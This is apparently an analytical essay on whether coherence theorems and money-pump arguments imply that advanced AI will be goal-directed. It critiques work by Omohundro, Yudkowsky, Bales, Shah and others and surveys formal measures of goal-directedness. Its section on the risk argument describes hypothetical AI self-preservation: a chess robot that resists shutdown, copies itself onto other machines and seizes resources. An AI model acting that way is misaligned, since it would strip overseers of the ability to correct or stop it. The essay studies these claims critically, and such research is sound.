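# Does Unexploitable Behavior Give AI Risk Arguments the Goal-Directedness They Need?

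## The argument from exploitation to dangerous goals

Coherence arguments come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. They hold that an agent whose preferences conflict in certain ways will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off with nothing in return. Since about 2008, some writers on artificial intelligence have used these arguments to predict how very capable machines will behave. They reason that such a machine will not let itself be exploited this way, so its preferences will be consistent and it will therefore act as if it has goals. They add that most goals give a powerful agent reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The argument is attractive because it seems to work without any knowledge of how the machine works or what it wants, but critics dispute nearly every step.

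### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Preferring one option to another here means only being disposed to choose it when both are available, so the agent need not have feelings. The agent also prefers more money to less, and it will pay a cent to act on any of its fruit preferences.

The agent starts with an apple. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and a cent, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers a banana for the cherry and a cent, and finally the apple for the banana and a cent. The agent accepts both offers, so it has its apple back but is three cents poorer. Its tastes have not changed, so the trader can repeat the trades.

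Decision theorists call this a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off than before. An agent is exploitable if its choices can lead to a certain loss that it could have avoided. The fruit agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, in this case keeping the apple, never does worse and sometimes does better by the agent's own preferences.

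An agent with cyclic preferences can lose resources even without a trader running a money pump. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, using up time and energy. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would end the driving, but the argument gives no reason to favor one of the six possible strict rankings over another.

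### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. No such numbers exist for the fruit agent, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's.

Most choices carry some uncertainty, and there the relevant quantity is expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a small bet on the weather. A walker thinks rain 60% likely. Carrying an umbrella means staying dry but encumbered, with a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker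 should take the umbrella. Now change the three utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, and the advice flips. So the numbers have to carry more than a ranking. They have to record how large the gaps between outcomes are relative to one another. (Doubling every number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice.)

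An observer can find numbers like that for an agent if its preferences over prospects meet four conditions. Prospects are outcomes or gambles over outcomes.

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
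- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, the agent always acts to maximize the expected value of some utility function. An agent is coherent if some utility function represents it in this way. The theorem does not involve money or loss. Money pumps are supposed to show separately that an agent loses money by breaking an axiom.

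The fruit cycle covers transitivity. For independence, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introductory essay by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017; reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2019), adapts an experiment called the Allais paradox. Given a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the sure million. Given a choice between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, most take the 45% chance. Yet the second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether you get to play at all. If the utility of $0 is zero, taking the sure million implies U($1M) > 0.9 × U($5M). Taking the 45% chance implies 0.45 × U($5M) > 0.5 × U($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5M) > U($1M). No utility function satisfies both inequalities.

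A switch and a coin toss can turn this into a loss. The switch starts at the sure million, and the toss decides whether the agent gets the prize on the switch or nothing. Before the toss, the agent faces the 50% and 45% gambles, so it pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If it wins the toss, it faces the original choice again and pays another cent to move the switch back to the sure million. Either way, the agent ends up with what it would have had by leaving the switch alone, minus a cent or two. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that demonstrations like these are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and that mathematicians would not count them as proofs.

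Theorems of this sort can support the claim that an agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility, but not the claim that it calculates expected utilities. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget wants to save as many lives as possible. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, an observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000. He may have no figure in mind, and may find the idea of one repugnant. He may just have rearranged the budget until he could not see how to save anyone else. Omohundro went further and made a claim about internal workings. He thought that advanced systems would come to represent their utility functions explicitly and would guard them against alteration.

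### From coherence to danger

Laid out in full, the risk argument runs like this.

1. Capable AI systems will avoid exploitation.
2. A system that avoids exploitation must be coherent.
3. A coherent system is goal-directed: it selects actions because they bring about certain outcomes, across varied circumstances.
4. A goal-directed system seeks resources that help with most goals, such as money and computing power, and resists interference, including shutdown.
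5. A powerful system that does these things endangers people.

Most of the argument is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), the conference paper he presented in the talk. He predicted that a chess-playing robot, unless designed with great care, will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. He calls a system exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Market rivals and competing species have an incentive to find such weaknesses, but this creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently using. An AI that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every weakness it might have and remove those that don't take too many resources to fix. The robot wins no more games once it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad result by its own standard. Resources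 help with nearly any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) repeats this point, adding that most goals need matter and computation, and that more of both usually allows better outcomes.

Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. The chess robot has the goal of winning from the outset, and consistency only improves how it pursues that goal. Because he assumed the goals, he never had to show that coherence produces goal-directedness. Anyone who starts from unexploitable behavior alone must show this before concluding that a system has goals.

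*The Basic AI Drives* also has a gap earlier in its argument. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, objects that a theorem that inconsistent agents can lose assets does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. Omohundro himself said that real agents can only be approximately rational.

Yudkowsky filled in some of this with *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. Its argument does not depend on a machine that studies decision theory and reforms itself. In its example, a traveler spends $150 on three taxi rides and ends up where it started. It is enough for somebody to notice the missing $150, even if nobody objects to the behavior as irrational. The agent or its programmers might notice, or a training process might simply reward the cheaper behavior. Enough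 pressure of this kind should remove any waste that is easy to spot and fix.

People who cite Yudkowsky for the whole five-step argument tend to omit his qualifications. The Arbital article grants that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any real agent. It argues that humans will not be able to predict any large and specific violation of coherence by a highly optimized agent, because the agent could remove any violation simple enough for a human to foresee. It also allows that some inconsistencies may not harm the agent, and that some designs may escape the pressure toward coherence, such as a system that gets its power from sheer computation on fixed algorithms and cannot modify itself. It warns developers not to base a safety plan on the assumption that advanced agents become coherent. The later essay recommends expected utility as an "interim answer" about how such machines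 will look to us, approximately and barring special cases, and adds that coherence does not determine what an agent values. Neither text derives the resource-seeking or the danger from coherence.

### Bales on the early steps

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Harris summarizes for the Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Adam Bales breaks the opening of the argument into three premises. EXPLOITABILITY is the premise that a money pump, or something like one, can justify each of the four axioms, so that any agent that breaks an axiom is open to a guaranteed loss. AVOIDANCE is the premise that human-level AI will not be open to such losses. INFORMATIVENESS is the premise that knowing a system behaves as if it maximized expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Bales rejects all three, the last because any behavior fits some utility function.

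His case against EXPLOITABILITY depends on continuity. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* had already complained that it argued for transitivity and independence but not for completeness and continuity. Another commenter, John Wentworth, replied that the essay relies on different theorems, such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, and that critics who know only the four-axiom version are criticizing the wrong argument. A third doubted that Wald's theorem could support the essay's argument, since the theorem appears to assume probabilities from the start.

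Bales stays with the four axioms and asks what happens to an agent that violates continuity. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, but finds C so bad that it prefers B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A-minus be the same as A except that the agent has paid one penny, and suppose it still prefers A-minus to B. By transitivity, it prefers A-minus to every one of those gambles. So it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, and so on without end.

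This spending is not a money pump, though it may look strange. Each penny removes a real risk, and the agent never ends up back where it started with less money. Bales calls the pattern quasi-exploitation and sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI to avoid it. A system built to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and pay a fixed amount to reduce the chance of it, however slightly. Such a system would still be hard to swindle. If someone promises infinite value in return for £100, the system can consider whether they are lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere.

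Avoiding exploitation does not guarantee that an agent satisfies all four axioms, so the step from avoidance to coherence is unsupported as it stands. In practice, this seems to weaken the risk argument only modestly. Bales points out that theorists have formal models of agents that don't satisfy continuity, and an agent that puts one goal absolutely ahead of another could seek resources as strongly as any expected utility maximizer. Completeness may be the more serious weakness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the general claim that an agent must be coherent to avoid dominated strategies, and he denies that a money pump for completeness works when the agent is an AI. Bales suspects that it does work for his own purpose of modeling behavior.

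Bales challenges AVOIDANCE by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of avoiding exploitation. There is good reason to accept the premise, since engineers, market selection and AI tools will all push systems toward competence, and exploitable preferences get in the way of competence. But organizations under heavy competitive pressure go on using exploitable procedures, such as majority voting. Suppose a board has three members with transitive preferences: Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still let boards vote, presumably because hardly anyone manages to exploit them or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, which at least casts doubt on the idea that more intelligence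 brings more consistency.

Protection from money pumps is less useful than one might think. An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless an adversary runs it, and to do that the adversary must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the goods to trade. Con artists mostly rely on false information and economic power, and satisfying the axioms protects against neither. Consistency also takes effort that an agent could put into, say, understanding financial markets, and full expected utility reasoning over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable.

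Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits. He falls back on the weaker claim that pressure will push AI toward behavior that approximates expected utility maximization, especially in situations that it faces often and where exploitation is a real danger. The Arbital article had claimed something similar. This weaker claim may also be nearly all that the risk argument needs, since the worrying encounters are those between a machine and people who are trying to control it, and a system that is coherent only in those encounters would be worrying enough. So the objections to AVOIDANCE narrow the argument's first step but do not eliminate it.

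One of the costs on Bales's list, though, has a different implication, which is that an agent that repairs its preferences may lose something it now cares about. Imagine an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its own successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must drop one of these three and perhaps reverse it. If it reverses its preference for C over A, the successor will pay to trade C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse.

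An agent can avoid exploitation without making its preferences consistent. The fruit agent could keep all three of its preferences, resolve to swap the apple for a cherry, and then turn down every later offer, including the banana it would rather have. The agent with the switch could pay the first cent and refuse to pay the second. Their preferences would still be inconsistent, but neither agent would end up back where it started at a loss. Decision theorists call this resolute choice, which means carrying out an adopted plan by resolve, even when present preferences favor departing from it. The later steps of the risk argument, about goals, resources and danger, concern agents whose preferences a utility function can represent. It is unclear whether those steps still follow for a capable system that protects itself by commitment and leaves its preferences unchanged.

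## The kind of goal-directedness that risk arguments need

Whether an agent that protects itself by commitment is dangerous depends on what "goal-directed" means in the later steps of the risk argument. If the definition is loose enough, every machine has goals, and the claim that systems with goals gather resources and resist shutdown is false, since most machines do neither. A strict definition makes the danger easier to derive, but it also makes it harder to show that a coherent system must be goal-directed. One way to choose a definition is to start from the danger and work out what a system must be like to produce it.

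### Five properties

Omohundro's prediction about the chess robot depends on five facts about the robot. If any one of them did not hold, the prediction would fail or be much weaker.

- The robot cares about outcomes. This means only that it selects moves because they lead to wins, and would select others if they stopped doing so. Suppose instead that it always plays the move its handbook lists for the position. Then it has no reason to stop a hand reaching for the switch, unless the handbook has an entry for hands.
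- It cares over long periods. A robot that cares only about the board one second from now gains nothing by breaking into other computers, because the break-in pays off too late.
- It pursues wins across contexts, by any means it has. An ordinary chess program compares legal chess moves and nothing else. Disabling the off switch is not a chess move, so the program never considers it, however well it plays.
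- More resources would help it. A robot that wants to lose its next game can resign on move one, and a warehouse full of processors would not make the loss any more complete.
- It is competent. A robot with Omohundro's goal and the abilities of a mouse might struggle when someone came to switch it off, but it would not get far.

Each property comes in degrees, and presumably the danger does too. The list also doesn't specify the goal, so a robot could have all five properties and do no harm if its goal included letting its owner switch it off. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) includes the missing premise about goals when he states the risk argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*: very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and a goal that is even slightly wrong will set them against people.

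Nothing on the list mentions a utility function. Shah's next essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), argues that the problems people attribute to expected utility maximizers are problems with goal-directed systems, or with systems that explicitly maximize a reward. Intelligence does not make a system goal-directed either. A system might know how to bring about many outcomes and still choose its actions by a rule that does not use this knowledge. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but this is a fact about builders that coherence theorems cannot establish. He does expect a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behavior.

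### Predicting behavior in new situations

Shah's own notion of goal-directedness concerns what a system does in new circumstances. He compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses minimax, which works through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically under the normal rules. But if the rules are reversed, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anybody.

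On this view, a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, you can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. The risk argument relies on this kind of prediction, since people expect a robot to resist shutdown even when no one has yet tried to shut it down. Shah treats gathering power and resources as a consequence of goal-directedness, not as part of its definition. That is the right choice for testing the argument, because otherwise step 4 would be true by definition and all the difficulty would lie in step 3.

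Shah acknowledges that he knows of no theory that explains why "human well-being" should count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" should not. Whether a system searches through actions for the best one doesn't settle the matter, since a program could search for actions that begin with the letter A, and many humans pursue goals without any fixed goal in the brain to search with. One commenter objected that something goal-directed must have produced the lookup table. Shah agreed that some goal distinguishes the table's moves from all the possible ones, but replied that this goal need not be inside the system or long-term.

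The claim "we can predict this system by assuming a goal" is also ambiguous, as Shah himself points out. It may describe the system, if the predictions are precise and hold up in new situations, or it may describe our own ignorance, if we assume a goal only because we have no better model. In the second case, it is a bad idea to apply the assumption to extreme scenarios such as a struggle over an off switch, because that is where we should be least sure of it.

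### Usefulness to an observer

In a 2019 reply to Shah's essay, Ronny Fernandez accepted that being describable as a utility maximizer doesn't show that a system is goal-directed, since even a robot that only twitches fits the description. But he thought it mattered whether the description is useful, and proposed that a system seems goal-directed to you if modeling it as an expected utility maximizer is your best way of predicting it.

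He had two kinds of usefulness in mind. The first is saving effort. You could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code on paper, but it is easier to ask what you would play in its position if you were trying to win. The second is compression. By this test, a system is goal-directed if the shortest computer program that predicts its behavior does so by modeling the world and picking whatever serves a goal. The twitching robot fails because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter. Fernandez added that systems worth modeling as maximizers will mostly pursue computing power and survival, because that is what you would do in their place with their goals.

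Shah answered that the proposal explains why people call some things goal-directed, but that as an argument for risk it would also apply to laptops. Many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, but that doesn't give them reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez replied that his definition also covers mice, which are not dangerous, and that danger increases with the power of the optimizer that the best model describes.

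This reply deals with the mouse, which has goals but lacks competence. It doesn't really deal with the laptop, whose owner assumes it has a goal because they don't know how it works. An engineer would drop that assumption, and the laptop would be just as dangerous as before. The compression version does better here, since the length of the shortest program that predicts the behavior doesn't depend on what the owner knows. The length can still vary with the programming language, by up to a constant. Fernandez considered this harmless, though the constant could exceed the difference in length for any particular system. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program.

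Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned a similar idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for the same behavior. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent explanation names a function that the system optimizes, more or less well. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

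where each probability on the right averages over many possible agents or many possible devices.

"Agents and Devices" tests this calculation on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible agent tries to reach one balloon and makes errors at some rate. The possible devices react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about 10^14 different deterministic rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favored an agent by more than 900 to 1. The calculation still favored an agent when the triangle took 66 steps on a route that needed 36, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple reactive rule would have been very unlikely to get there.

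In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. An agent was overwhelmingly the better explanation if the calculation allowed agents to switch goals partway, but a device explained the path better if each agent had to keep one goal throughout. So an observer can mistake a purposeful system for a mechanism by failing to consider the kind of purpose it has.

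The method improves on Fernandez's first version because it makes the observer's assumptions explicit and tests the goal against a rival explanation. But it gives odds of 900 to 1 that the triangle flying to its balloon is an agent, and that triangle is harmless. A high probability shows that a goal explains the behavior on this grid, but not how long the system would pursue the goal, what else it would do to reach it, or whether it would behave this way elsewhere.

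### A numerical score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. An analyst has to supply a causal model, which lists variables and records which influence which; the variables to treat as decisions; a utility function over some of the variables; and the system's policy, the rule that gives its action for every possible history.

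Their main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. For each level of success the mouse could have at getting cheese, from worst to best, they take the policy that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. The result is a family of predictions about how a cheese-seeking mouse of greater or lesser skill would behave. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

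MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | O_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here U is the utility function, π is the policy under study, and π′ is any member of the family. The sum runs over the decisions D. O_D is whatever directly influences decision D (for the mouse, the side the cheese is on), and n_D is the number of options at D. E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives it an 80% chance of doing so, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. (So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the result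 is an accident, and not whether the result is good or bad by the utility function.)

A score of zero means that assuming this utility function predicts the behavior no better than guessing. The mouse may be moving at random, its actions may not affect whether it gets cheese, or it may be after something else. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time and scores zero for cheese, even though its movements are regular.

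An analyst who doesn't know the system's goal can apply the formula to a set of candidate utility functions and take the highest score. The set has to be limited, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if some candidate rewards the exact actions it takes, and the measure then can't tell such policies apart. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting analysts restrict utility functions to variables that exclude the system's actions, such as the states that result from them. Penalizing complicated utility functions would also work. Either way, the score depends on which candidates the analyst chooses, so a system that scores low may have a goal the analyst left out. MacDermott and colleagues advise reading the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that certain variables provide.

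An agent can also get a high score for a goal other than its real one. In one experiment, an agent followed the best possible policy for reaching a target area on a small grid. When the researchers enlarged the area from one square to four, the agent's score for its real goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The highest score among a broad class of utility functions stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than its real one explained its behavior better.

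This matters most for the risk argument when goals concern different times. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a later variable only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier variable is at least as high. An agent working toward next week therefore also looks goal-directed toward tomorrow. That makes goals easier to detect, but we can't tell from a high score for tomorrow whether the system has any longer-term concern, which is one of the five properties.

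The score also covers only the situations that the system meets. Two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if one early difference sends them into different parts of the environment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues test whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size for slowing the water in a pipe, but it fails the test because it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if the heater had been rewired to cool. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say something similar about most reinforcement learning systems, which would change their policy only if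 someone retrained them.

This test matches the "because" in the first property rather well. But MacDermott and colleagues point out a technical weakness in the formal version, which depends on labeling some variables as mechanisms. A model of the same mouse contains an agent only if it includes those labels.

### Looking inside the system

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts that any purely behavioral account can capture the goal-directedness that risk arguments need. In his view, these arguments mainly lack an explanation of what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent utility maximizer, not a stronger reason to think that advanced AI will be coherent. If preferences are just patterns in behavior, every system has them. To understand goals, he thinks, people need to understand concepts, instincts and desires, and the roles these play in a system's thinking.

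Ngo compares utility to the health points of computer game characters, who die when their points run out. One could prove theorems about these health points, which obviously have something to do with real health. When another participant replied that such theorems would be a great advance for doctors deciding whom to treat first, Ngo agreed that they might help with that. But an engineer trying to build the artificial liver with the most health points would have no idea what to do with the cells. Ngo thinks people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities are making the same mistake as this engineer.

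Ngo seems right about prediction and less clearly right about definition. The two tic-tac-toe players behave alike under the usual rules but differently when the rules change, so their behavior across all possible situations does distinguish them. A definition can refer to all of those situations, even though an experimenter can't test them all. The situations that matter most for the risk argument are those in which a powerful system has a real chance to escape control, and nobody can safely test those. To say anything in advance about what a system would do in them, people need either a good theory of how it came to behave as it does or some knowledge of its internal workings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) takes the second approach and examines how an agent represents and uses its goal.

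Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this will work either. Different systems, or even different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse can be searching for cheese while it is aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, but grant that the classifier might be at fault. The result is weak evidence about capable planners, because a small network that sorts points into two groups has little that one would call a goal.

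Their broader conclusion is that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement depends on how the analyst models the system. Some of their cases against MEG do little to weaken the risk argument. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random movement and perfect pursuit of the black hole then look the same, so it is unclear whether to call the mouse goal-directed. But this mouse has no use for resources and no reason to resist anyone, so the risk argument does not depend on the answer.

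Their point about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want it now or at some time. Similarly, the chess robot might want to win this game or as many games as possible. Both descriptions fit everything it does during a single game, but only the second gives it a reason to copy itself onto other machines. How anyone models the robot does not affect whether it will do that, but an analyst who has seen only ordinary play will have trouble finding out.

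### Four test cases

The table applies the accounts to a thermostat, a program that finds the fastest route on a map, a chess program that searches through moves, and an agent that keeps to a plan it no longer prefers. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat and a program that plays Go, and Fernandez discusses a chess program. The remaining entries come from applying the definitions.

| | Thermostat | Route planner | Chess program | Plan-keeping agent |
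|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah: does a goal predict behavior in new situations? | No, it fails if the heater starts to cool | On new maps, but not beyond maps | In new positions, but not beyond the board | Only if the plan specifies an outcome |
| Fernandez: does assuming a goal help the observer? | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the observer knows the plan |
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device? | Borderline | Agent | Agent | Depends on which agents the observer considers |
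| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG score | High for room temperature | High for travel time | High for winning, zero for staying switched on | Zero or high, depending on the candidates |
| Ngo: does a goal guide its thinking? | No | Only about routes | Only about chess | Yes, if the plan represents a goal |
| Properties it lacks | Nearly all | Long periods, varied contexts | Long periods, varied contexts | Possibly none |

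The fruit agent, with its circular preferences, shows why the plan-keeper's score varies so much. Suppose the agent always makes one swap it likes and then refuses every other offer. It ends with a cherry if it starts with an apple, an apple if it starts with a banana, and a banana if it starts with a cherry. We can treat this as a single choice of final fruit, ignoring the cents and assuming each starting fruit is equally likely.

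A utility function over the final fruit alone makes the same prediction whatever fruit the agent started with. The agent ends up with each fruit a third of the time, so no such prediction beats random guessing, and the agent scores zero for every one of these functions. If the functions can also depend on the starting fruit, one of them fits perfectly and the score is log 3, or about 1.10. The agent behaves the same way in both calculations, but an analyst who considered only final outcomes would find no sign of a goal, even though the agent was carrying out a plan without error.

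A chess program can pass most of these tests for goal-directedness and remain harmless, because its choices take nothing outside the game into account. This is a problem for risk arguments that rely on Fernandez's proposal, a high probability of being an agent, or a high MEG score. Each of these can give good evidence that a goal explains a system's observed behavior. None of them justifies the claim that the system would defend itself or gather resources in a new situation, and coherence alone justifies it even less.

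An account of goal-directedness can support the risk argument if it implies something about how a system would behave in those new situations. Shah's notion does, provided that the goal predicts the system's behavior there and isn't just a label for behavior we can't explain. The test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects does too, and so would a cognitive account of the kind Ngo wants, if anyone could supply one. Someone would still have to show that the goal is long-term, that more resources would serve it and that the system is capable enough to act on it.

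None of these accounts requires the system's preferences to be consistent. A plan to swap one piece of fruit and then stop is harmless, but a plan to secure some distant outcome by whatever means work could give an agent all five properties, even if the preferences behind it are circular.

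## Two ways to stop being exploited: changing preferences and keeping commitments

An agent with circular preferences can escape money pumps by changing one of those preferences to break the circle, or by keeping them all and committing to a plan. Only the first clearly leaves the agent with preferences that a utility function can represent, so the step from "unexploitable" to "coherent" holds only if commitment also amounts to having such preferences.

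### One pump, four agents

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A-minus is A less a penny. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it still prefers A-minus to B because a penny is too little to reverse that preference. It presumably also prefers C to A-minus, since it prefers C even to A.

The agent holds A, and a trader offers to swap it for C. If the agent accepts, the trader offers B for C, and if it accepts again, A-minus for B. Any refusal ends the trading, and the agent knows all of this from the start. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, insists that the agent know this, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with your preferences.

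An agent that looks only at the present choice takes C, then B, then A-minus, and so pays a penny for something it could have kept for free.

An agent that reasons backward considers the last trade first. If it held B, it would trade it for A-minus. Accepting B would therefore leave it with A-minus, and it prefers C to A-minus, so if it held C, it would refuse B and keep C. Since it prefers C to A, it trades A for C and stops. It has lost nothing, even though its preferences still form a circle.

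The trader can catch this agent by rearranging the offers. The agent starts with A, and the trader first offers A-minus in exchange, in effect asking for a penny to stop trading. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses again, C. This time any acceptance ends the trading. The agent works backward as before. At the last offer it would take C over A, so refusing B would leave it with C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B if it got that far. But it prefers A-minus to B, so it accepts the first offer and pays the penny. It could have kept A by refusing all three offers, but it can foresee that it would not refuse C.

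Gustafsson relies on this version because the recommended choice ends the trading, so the argument doesn't have to assume that the agent trusts itself to choose sensibly even at points it could reach only by mistake. Another version, in which the trader repeats rejected offers, also exploits the backward reasoner but needs that assumption. He also describes a longer chain of offers in which the same reasoning makes the agent pay over a million dollars, provided that adding the same small sum to A, B and C doesn't change its preferences among them.

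Oddly, the short-sighted agent does fine here. It keeps A when offered A-minus, keeps A when offered B, and then swaps A for C. A trader who wants to profit from an agent's circular preferences has to know how the agent reasons as well as what it prefers.

A repaired agent is safe in both cases, but the repair determines what it ends up with. If it now ranks A above B and B above C, it keeps A. If it has reversed its preference for A over B, it ranks them B, C, A and trades until it has B. If it has reversed its preference for B over C, it ranks them C, A, B and ends with C. A committed agent is equally safe and can also end with A, B or C, depending on its plan.

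| Agent | Offers of C, B, A-minus | Offers of A-minus, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the present choice | A-minus | C |
| Reasons backward | C | A-minus |
| Repaired to rank A, B, C | A | A |
| Repaired to rank B, C, A | B | B |
| Repaired to rank C, A, B | C | C |
| Committed | A, B or C, by plan | A, B or C, by plan |

### Circular preferences don't pick a plan

The last row of the table leaves out a difficulty for the committed agent. The repaired agent has a favorite result, so it knows what to aim for. The committed agent's preferences are still circular. It prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, so whichever result it might plan for, it prefers another. If it follows the usual rule of choosing a result to which it prefers no other, it can't settle on a plan.

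Gustafsson discusses a weaker rule that helps a little more. It discards an option if some rival beats it and also beats everything it beats. The rule discards A-minus, because A beats both A-minus and B, the only option that A-minus beats, but it keeps A, B and C. So circular preferences are enough to rule out paying for nothing, but not to choose among the three remaining plans.

The rule also doesn't help an agent that applies it afresh at every step. Suppose the agent plans to accept C, then B, and then stop. Once it holds B, A is no longer available, and it must choose between B and A-minus. It prefers A-minus, so the rule now permits only A-minus, and the agent pays the penny. To avoid this, the agent has to keep to its plan, and something other than its preferences has to choose that plan.

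The tie-breaker could be a coin toss, a habit of keeping what the agent already has, or a default that a programmer wrote. The choice affects how closely keeping commitments resembles changing preferences. If the tie-breaker is a fixed ranking (B if available, otherwise C, otherwise A), the agent behaves just like one whose preferences were changed to rank B, C, A, for as long as its plans last. If the tie-breaker is to keep what it has, the agent keeps A when it starts with A and B when it starts with B, and no ranking of the three options explains both choices.

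### A case where the plan comes ready-made

Commitment looks much better when the problem is impatience, which is the case people usually have in mind when they praise it. An agent might value x dollars arriving in d days at x/(1 + d), and have a choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0 the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. On day 21 both are worth 10. On day 30 the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the agent takes the $100.

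This agent is exploitable. Suppose it starts with a claim to the $100. On day 0 it will pay a cent to swap this for a claim to the $110, and on day 30 it will pay another cent to swap back. It ends up with the same $100, minus two cents.

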